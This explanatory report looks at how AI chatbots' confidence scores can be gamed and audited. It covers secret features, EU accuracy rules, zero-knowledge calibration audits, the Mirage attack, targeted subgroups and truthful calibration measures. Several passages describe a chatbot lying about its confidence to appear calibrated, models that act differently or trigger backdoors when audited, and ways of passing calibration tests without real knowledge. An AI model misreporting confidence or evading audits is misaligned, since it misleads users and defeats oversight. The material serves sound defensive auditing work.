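In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) find that a designer who draws rules at random does better by revealing each draw before the applicant responds. This seems to conflict with keeping features private, but in their model a separate opponent chooses which applicants arrive, and the random draw stops that opponent from predicting the rule. Applicants who know the rule respond to it predictably, which makes them easier to learn from. On the purchasing platform, the developer who responds is also the opponent, and would spend $60,000 on faking whichever check the platform revealed.

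Rotating the checks on a schedule is weaker than drawing one for each decision. A check that stays in use for a month is a fixed secret rule for that month, and a developer can change a hosted chatbot at any time. Rotation also makes January's scores hard to compare with February's.

Random draws are also less fair, because an honest chatbot that passes one check and fails the other will earn the label half the time, by luck. Someone also has to verify that the draws are random, since a platform could quietly pick the easier check for a favoured client. Geary and Gouk suggest audited or publicly verifiable randomness.

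### Ciphers, search engines and credit scores

Cryptographers have long distrusted secret methods. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An enemy can't guess the key from general knowledge because it is random, and its owner can replace it after a leak. Publishing the rest of the system lets other experts find its weaknesses.

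A feature list makes a poor cryptographic key because there are only so many ways to measure whether a chatbot's answers agree, and a designer whose list leaks can't easily invent another that works as well. A random draw or a set of test questions that nobody has seen is much closer to a key. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the designer would publish the method and keep only the draw or the questions secret until the test is over.

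Google's founders published their original method of ranking pages by the links between them, and website owners responded by creating networks of worthless links. Google now gives general advice but keeps the details of its ranking private and changes them often. This secrecy has made manipulation slower and more expensive but has not ended it, and an industry still makes a living from working out what raises a page's position.

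Credit scoring is also partly secret. Cohen and colleagues cite a source that describes the formula behind the American FICO score as "a closely guarded secret", though one whose general layout is known. Ghalme and colleagues describe how campaigners in Germany asked the public to donate their data to help reconstruct the secret formula of the credit bureau SCHUFA. Hardt and colleagues had already warned that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because information leaks, and outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions.

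Credit scores remain useful partly because some of the behaviour they measure is hard to fake. People know that paying bills on time helps, but the main way to build that record is to pay on time for years. A confidence estimator based on agreement lacks this protection, so it would depend far more on keeping its features secret.

### What European law requires

A company that keeps its features private may still have to publish how accurate its product is. The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must state a system's accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in its instructions for use.

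These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

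Article 15 concerns the system's accuracy, and a provider could apparently satisfy it without publishing an estimator's features or weights. The declaration could still expose crude gaming. If the chatbot in the earlier example were part of a hiring tool, its provider would have to declare an accuracy of about 57.5% on similar questions, while the tool displayed an average confidence of 95%.

Article 15 leaves room for judgement about which metrics are relevant, so a provider might declare accuracy on easy questions or leave out any measure of calibration. Under the same article, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, identifies open questions about how to apply both the accuracy rules and the Act's transparency rules in Article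 13. An ordinary trivia or homework chatbot would generally fall outside the high-risk rules, so most people who see a confidence signal would gain nothing from these duties even after 2027.

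## Auditing confidence signals

A provider can declare an accuracy figure or display a confidence score that is wrong, so an auditor has to check them. If a chatbot shows "95%", the auditor needs to confirm that the number came from the estimation method the provider describes, applied to the model customers use rather than a better one kept for inspections. The score also has to match accuracy on new questions that the provider could not prepare for. It has to match within each topic and user group too, because a score that is right on average can still mislead patients or people who write in Japanese.

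A system can pass one of these checks and fail the others. The bridge chatbot that always repeats its first answer has a score of 0.95 that a real estimator produced, and only fresh questions would show that the score is misleading. If a developer puts "60%" beside every answer, that figure may match the system's overall accuracy but be far too low for easy subjects and far too high for hard ones.

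### How Confidential Guardian works

Companies rarely let outsiders inspect their models. Confidential Guardian, a defence designed by Rabanser and colleagues, lets an auditor test a model's calibration without seeing the model. The same researchers designed the Mirage attack, which lowers a model's confidence for chosen customers.

1. The auditor supplies a reference dataset of past cases with known outcomes, and publishes the number of confidence bins and the largest error it will tolerate, α.
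2. The lender commits to its model. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope, because the auditor can't see the contents and the lender can't change them later.
3. For each case, the lender computes a prediction and proves that the committed model produced it.
4. The lender sorts the predictions into bins by confidence. It keeps hidden totals of the cases, the confidence and the correct predictions in each bin.
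5. The lender proves whether the gap between accuracy and average confidence is below α in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Steps 3 to 5 use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. In this system, each hidden value *x* has a tag:

$$M = K + \Delta x$$

The lender holds *x* and *M*, and the auditor holds the secret numbers *K* and Δ. If *K* is 5, Δ is 7 and *x* is 3, the tag *M* is 26. The lender would need a tag of 33 to pretend later that *x* was 4, and it can't work that out without knowing Δ. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing is hopeless. Adding the tags of two values gives a valid tag for their sum, so the lender can total a bin without revealing any single case.

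### Detection and cost

Rabanser and colleagues ran the audit on models they had altered with Mirage. The table shows the gap between confidence and accuracy in the bin the attack targeted. The last column gives the time per case multiplied by the size of each reference dataset.

| Task | Gap in the targeted bin | Time per case | Data sent per case | Time for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
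| Predicting loan repayment | 0.11 | 0.42 seconds | 2.8 MB | About 1 hour |
| Predicting high income | 0.09 | 0.73 seconds | 4.8 MB | About 2 hours |
| Estimating age from faces | 0.33 | 333 seconds | 1.27 GB | About 18 days |
| Recognising objects in images | 0.58 | Under 333 seconds | Under 1.27 GB | Under 39 days |

The times are for a laptop, and those for the two image models are estimates. Auditing a small model for loan decisions is clearly practical on a laptop, but auditing the image models would require more computers or a smaller dataset.

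Checking every bin matters because the attack raised the overall ECE of the loan and income models only slightly. An auditor who looked only at that average might have passed both models, but the gaps of 0.11 and 0.09 in the targeted bins are much harder to overlook.

Choosing α is difficult because no real model is perfectly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, but their two image models had an ECE of about 0.07 before anyone tampered with them and would have failed an audit at that threshold. The researchers therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of an attack.

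The audit also depends on how many of the targeted cases are in the reference dataset. As the researchers removed these cases, the attack became much harder to detect. Even with none left, the models still looked slightly underconfident, probably because the attack had also affected similar cases.

### From classifiers to chatbots

Rabanser and colleagues built Confidential Guardian to catch suppressed confidence in classifiers. Its arithmetic works equally well for inflated confidence, because the gap in a bin has the same size in either direction. But an adversary who inflates scores can be more subtle. A chatbot seller can add just a few points to the confidence of every answer, while a lender has to push confidence low enough to send applicants into a slow review, which leaves a large gap. A weaker version of Mirage left a gap of only 0.04 for loans and 0.05 for incomes in the targeted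 bin, but the targeted applicants then looked more like everyone else, which made the attack less useful.

The proofs cannot detect gaming by themselves, so the audit depends on the comparison with correct answers. Marking a chatbot's answers is harder than marking a classifier's. When Meyer and colleagues corrected the benchmark's marking errors and dropped one disputed question, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 5. Errors of that size could use up an entire 5-point tolerance. In a separate test on biographies, an AI judge marked 20 claims as contradicted by Wikipedia and the researchers overturned 15 of the verdicts, so an auditor who trusted the judge could have accused an honest provider.

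Proofs for language models used to be very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token response from Llama 2 13B. The estimate appears to assume a separate 803-second proof for each token, although one proof can cover a whole passage. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, or about 0.4 seconds per token for Llama 2 13B.

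Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per active parameter per token for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, or roughly 0.02 seconds per token. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, and *Sable* does not yet hide the model from the auditor. FlashProve does hide the model, and needs 0.56 picoseconds by the same measure on a different model.

An audit of the estimator of Pedapati and colleagues looks feasible at a proving time of 0.02 seconds per token. The estimator uses about 25 answers per score. If each answer took 200 tokens, including the question, proving one score would take about 100 seconds, and proving the scores for 2,000 test questions would take a little over two days. This estimate excludes the translation software, the inference model and the random draws, which the proof would also have to cover. A reasoning model that writes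 thousands of tokens per answer would take far longer to audit.

Auditors can use spot checks that take less computation if the provider reveals a little information about the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks selected paths through a network and requires the provider to disclose the weights and activations along them. An auditor can verify the proof in about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM.

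### How a bad group hides in a good bin

An audit of every bin can still miss gaming. For example, a chatbot might display 95% confidence for all 500 answers in a bin, when 450 of them are 95% accurate and the other 50, on a topic the provider has targeted, are only 55% accurate.

| Answers displayed at 95% | Number | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 450 | 95% | 0 points |
| Targeted | 50 | 55% | 40 points |
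| Whole bin | 500 | 91% | 4 points |

An auditor with a 5-point threshold would pass this bin. Users who ask about the targeted topic would expect two or three errors in 50 answers but get 22 or 23.

The gap in the bin equals the gap in the targeted group multiplied by that group's share of the answers. With a 40-point gap, the provider could target up to 62 of the 500 answers before the bin failed. It could target more by understating its confidence in the other answers. If those were 98% accurate but still displayed 95%, it could target 93.

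Testing the topic separately would expose the problem quickly. If "95%" were accurate, six or fewer of 10 sampled answers would be correct only about once in 1,000 tries. At 55% accuracy, this would happen almost three times in four. An auditor who tests 1,000 groups whose stated confidence is accurate should expect about one false alarm, and can retest any suspicious group with new questions.

Subgroup tests are worthwhile even when nobody is gaming the confidence signal. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examines calibration in more than 100 languages. It reports that Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English, and that Aya, a family of models designed for many languages, was overconfident in every language.

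Grouping answers by topic and language may still be too coarse to reveal errors in confidence scores. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) looks at answers about computer security that had received scores between 70% and 80%. Sorting these answers by the model's written reasoning showed that the scores were too high in some groups and too low in others. These errors partly cancel out in the average for the topic. The paper proposes multicalibration, which adjusts scores until they match accuracy in many overlapping groups at once. This method requires marked answers that represent the questions people ask, and those are expensive to collect.

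No list of groups can cover everything. Twenty topics, ten languages and five age bands already make 1,000 combinations, and 50 questions for each would mean marking 50,000 answers. A provider could also target something that no auditor would think to list, such as a phrase that triggers a backdoor.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Good calibration does not prove that a forecaster can tell one case from another, as with the constant "60%" display. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, can distinguish between forecasters who are equally well calibrated. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. A forecaster who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% has a Brier score of 0, while one who always says 50% has a score of 0.25, though both are perfectly calibrated.

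Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. The forecaster must see each outcome before making the next forecast and be free to choose forecasts partly at random. Roughly, the method tracks past errors at each confidence level and picks the next forecast so that the errors tend to cancel. Without randomness, there is always some sequence of weather on which the forecaster does badly.

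Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this to almost any test an auditor might devise. The test must end after a fixed number of forecasts and pass a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, say at least 95% of the time. Some randomized strategy that uses no knowledge of what produces the outcomes will then also pass at least 95% of the time on every possible sequence.

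The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could report them and pass the test. The minimax theorem, a basic result about such games, implies that a forecaster who may randomise can do just as well without that information.

Adding more checks in advance does not solve the problem. Lehrer (2001) proved that a forecaster can pass every calibration test on a list, even an infinite one, if the tests are fixed beforehand. This result seems to apply to a live audit that tests calibration on a published list of topics.

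These theorems matter most when a provider sets the scores itself and learns whether each answer was right before scoring the next, as when its chatbot predicts football results and is marked every week. They do not directly help a provider that must commit to its model and estimator, answer every question in one batch and wait for the marks, because it has no chance to correct for earlier errors. The subgroup tests in the previous example would still work on that provider.

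Foster and Vohra's method passes a calibration test without inflating scores, because its forecasts of 80% come true about 80% of the time. But its forecasts may poorly distinguish events that happen from events that don't, so an auditor should report the Brier score or AUROC beside any measure of calibration.

Sandroni's strategy may be impossible to carry out in practice. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a quick test in which the outcomes can encode a large number followed by its prime factors. The test fails any forecaster who gave the correct factors a very low probability. A forecaster who could pass on every sequence could therefore factor large numbers, and much encryption relies on that being hard. Ordinary calibration tests can still be gamed, because Foster and Vohra supplied an explicit method for passing them.

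*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that rarely rejects the truth and that strategic forecasters cannot beat. Sandroni's theorem shows that no such test can guarantee a verdict by a fixed deadline, so the test is of little use to an auditor who has to sign a report.

### Measures that reward honest scores

Common measures of calibration can penalise honesty. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that is easy to adapt to a chatbot answering questions in sets of three. The chatbot has a 50% chance of getting the first question right, knows it will get the second wrong, and knows it will get the third right. Its honest confidence scores are 50%, 0% and 100%. But it will rarely be right on exactly half of the questions it scores at 50%, so those scores will usually turn out slightly miscalibrated.

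A dishonest chatbot can fix its calibration by lying about its confidence. In each set of answers, it marks the first at 50%. If that answer turns out to be right, the chatbot also marks the second, which it knows is wrong, at 50%. If the first turns out to be wrong, it instead marks the third, which it knows is right, at 50%. Every set then adds one right and one wrong answer to the 50% group, so calibration is perfect.

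Haghtalab and colleagues propose calculating the error on random subsets of the forecasts, so that a forecaster can't tell which past errors need cancelling. An honest forecaster's penalty is then within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

For questions sent in one batch, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, remove the advantage of lying completely. Their averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB, splits the answers at a random cut-off *q* between 0 and 1:

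$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,r_t\ge q}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2\right)\right]$$

Here *T* is the number of answers, *r*ₜ is the score for answer *t*, and *y*ₜ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The formula averages over all possible cut-offs.

Two answers are enough to show the difference from ECE. In the next table, one answer has a 90% chance of being right and the other 50%. ECE is calculated with each distinct score as its own group, and lower is better in both columns.

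| Scores displayed | Expected ECE | Expected ATB |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% (honest) | 0.34 | 0.085 |
| 70% and 70% | 0.27 | 0.085 |
| 95% and 95% | 0.30 | 0.148 |

Under ECE, a developer scores better by hiding which answer is doubtful, or even by exaggerating, than by being honest. The effect is extreme with so few answers and would shrink with many answers in each group. Under ATB, neither lie scores better than honesty. The honest scores only tie with 70% and 70% here, but Hartline and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly best when the questions are a random sample.

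The Brier score also rewards honesty, but it works poorly as a pass mark because an honest forecaster of coin tosses still scores 0.25. Even when a measure rewards honesty, a seller may accept a worse audit result if customers see only the "95%" confidence figure.

### Testing the features

An auditor can also test an estimator by changing an output's style or consistency while keeping its correctness fixed. To test style, the auditor replaces "possibly" with "definitely" in graded answers and scores them again. A good estimator's scores should barely change. To test consistency, the auditor replaces five varied answers with five copies of the first. The score for the invented formula in the bridge example then rises from 0.20 to 0.95.

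Natural agreement is evidence of correctness, so that jump is not necessarily a defect. Its size shows how much a provider could gain through repetition. If the gain is large, the auditor should look for signs that the provider has trained or programmed the chatbot to repeat itself.

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on image classifiers. They made very slight changes to photographs that left the classifier's answers the same. One model's calibration error rose from 4% to 24% when the changes raised confidence in those answers, and to 47% when they lowered confidence in the correct label.

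Emde and colleagues also calculate how bad calibration could get under any small change to the input. They start with a range that each answer's confidence cannot leave, then compute the worst possible Brier score by taking the bottom of the range for right answers and the top for wrong ones. With one right and one wrong answer, both between 0.7 and 0.9, the worst score is (0.3² + 0.9²) / 2 = 0.45. A guarantee like this would be valuable for chatbots, but the ranges come from adding numerical noise to images, and there is no simple equivalent for rewording a sentence.

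### Comparing independent signals

A second confidence signal can reveal a bad group that the auditor did not think to test. The theory comes from *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008), which considers two forecasters, one of whom keeps saying 40% on the days when the other says 30%. The event cannot happen on both 40% and 30% of those days, so at least one forecaster must be wrong.

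The cross-calibration test checks the accuracy of several forecasters together, for every combination of their forecasts. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass. An ignorant forecaster can cheat a calibration test when tested alone, but when tested alongside someone who knows the true probabilities, they will fail in all but a small set of cases (in a technical sense of "small"), whatever strategy they use.

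Suppose an unrelated estimator is applied to the bin of 500 answers and gives low scores to 40 of the 50 targeted answers and 20 of the ordinary ones. Those 60 answers would be about 68% accurate, 27 points below the displayed confidence of 95%. The auditor would find the problem without knowing which topic the provider had targeted.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, studied 30 open models on eight classification tasks and two tasks with free answers. On the classification tasks, they compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it assigned to its answer. They recommend checking whether the two rise and fall together, whether they are close in size, and whether stated confidence matches accuracy. When stated confidence is high but the model's internal probability is low, they suggest flagging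 the answer, withholding it or collecting more answers.

Comparing models' stated confidence with their internal probabilities can detect some kinds of inflation. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt made the models state higher confidence, but weakened the link between the two measures. An operator who used tone to make a chatbot sound surer might weaken it in the same way.

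However, using the mismatch to detect gaming would probably produce too many false alarms. Across individual answers, the average correlation between stated and internal confidence was only 0.135, so large disagreements must be common in honest models. Zhang and colleagues offer the flag as practical guidance but do not test whether it detects manipulation. They also warn that internal probabilities can be wrong. An auditor would do better to measure a model's normal rate of disagreement and look for sudden changes after an update.

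The signals also have to be hard to fake together, which rules out pairing two consistency features. Stated confidence and token probabilities make a better pair, although both failed on one backdoored model that Asad and colleagues tested. An auditor could also check agreement with another company's model. Outsiders can't make some comparisons on closed models, so an auditor may need the provider to disclose token probabilities or prove them cryptographically.

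### Who should audit, and how often

The auditor should not depend on the provider for test questions, grading or future business. Rabanser and colleagues note that a provider could supply the reference dataset itself, which would be cheaper, but everyone would then have to trust that the data are representative. That may be acceptable for a hospital checking its own software, but not for a company whose sales depend on the result. A regulator or a group of buyers could pay the auditor instead, and specialists could grade medical or legal answers.

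Annual audits would be too infrequent for a hosted chatbot, because the provider can change the model, its system prompt or the confidence estimator at any time. The auditor should retest after each change and run surprise tests in between to catch unannounced changes. An auditor needs about 120 graded answers per topic to notice a drop from 95% to 90% accuracy, or 2,400 for 20 topics. The auditor has to replace the questions after each test, since the provider has now seen them, and should reveal the new ones only after the provider has committed to a model.

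A provider could behave differently when it is being audited. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. A chatbot company could recognise an audit by the auditor's account, a burst of similar requests or the style of exam questions, and send the auditor's questions to a more accurate model. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary accounts, spreading their questions over several weeks and writing them as customers would.

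Random checks on real traffic are stronger. The provider would record a commitment for every answer, and the auditor would later pick some answers and demand proof that the approved model produced them. If the provider had used another model for 1% of answers, 300 random checks would catch it about 95% of the time. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a proof system for commercial chatbot services in which the provider fixes the weights at publication, so the provider could not switch them after learning which answers the auditor will check.

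Such proofs cannot rule out a single model that behaves differently when tested, for example because exam-style questions trigger a backdoor. The provider could commit to that model, use it for everyone and pass every proof. To catch this, the auditor would have to get customers' permission to mark a random sample of the answers they received, then compare the marks with the confidence scores those customers saw.
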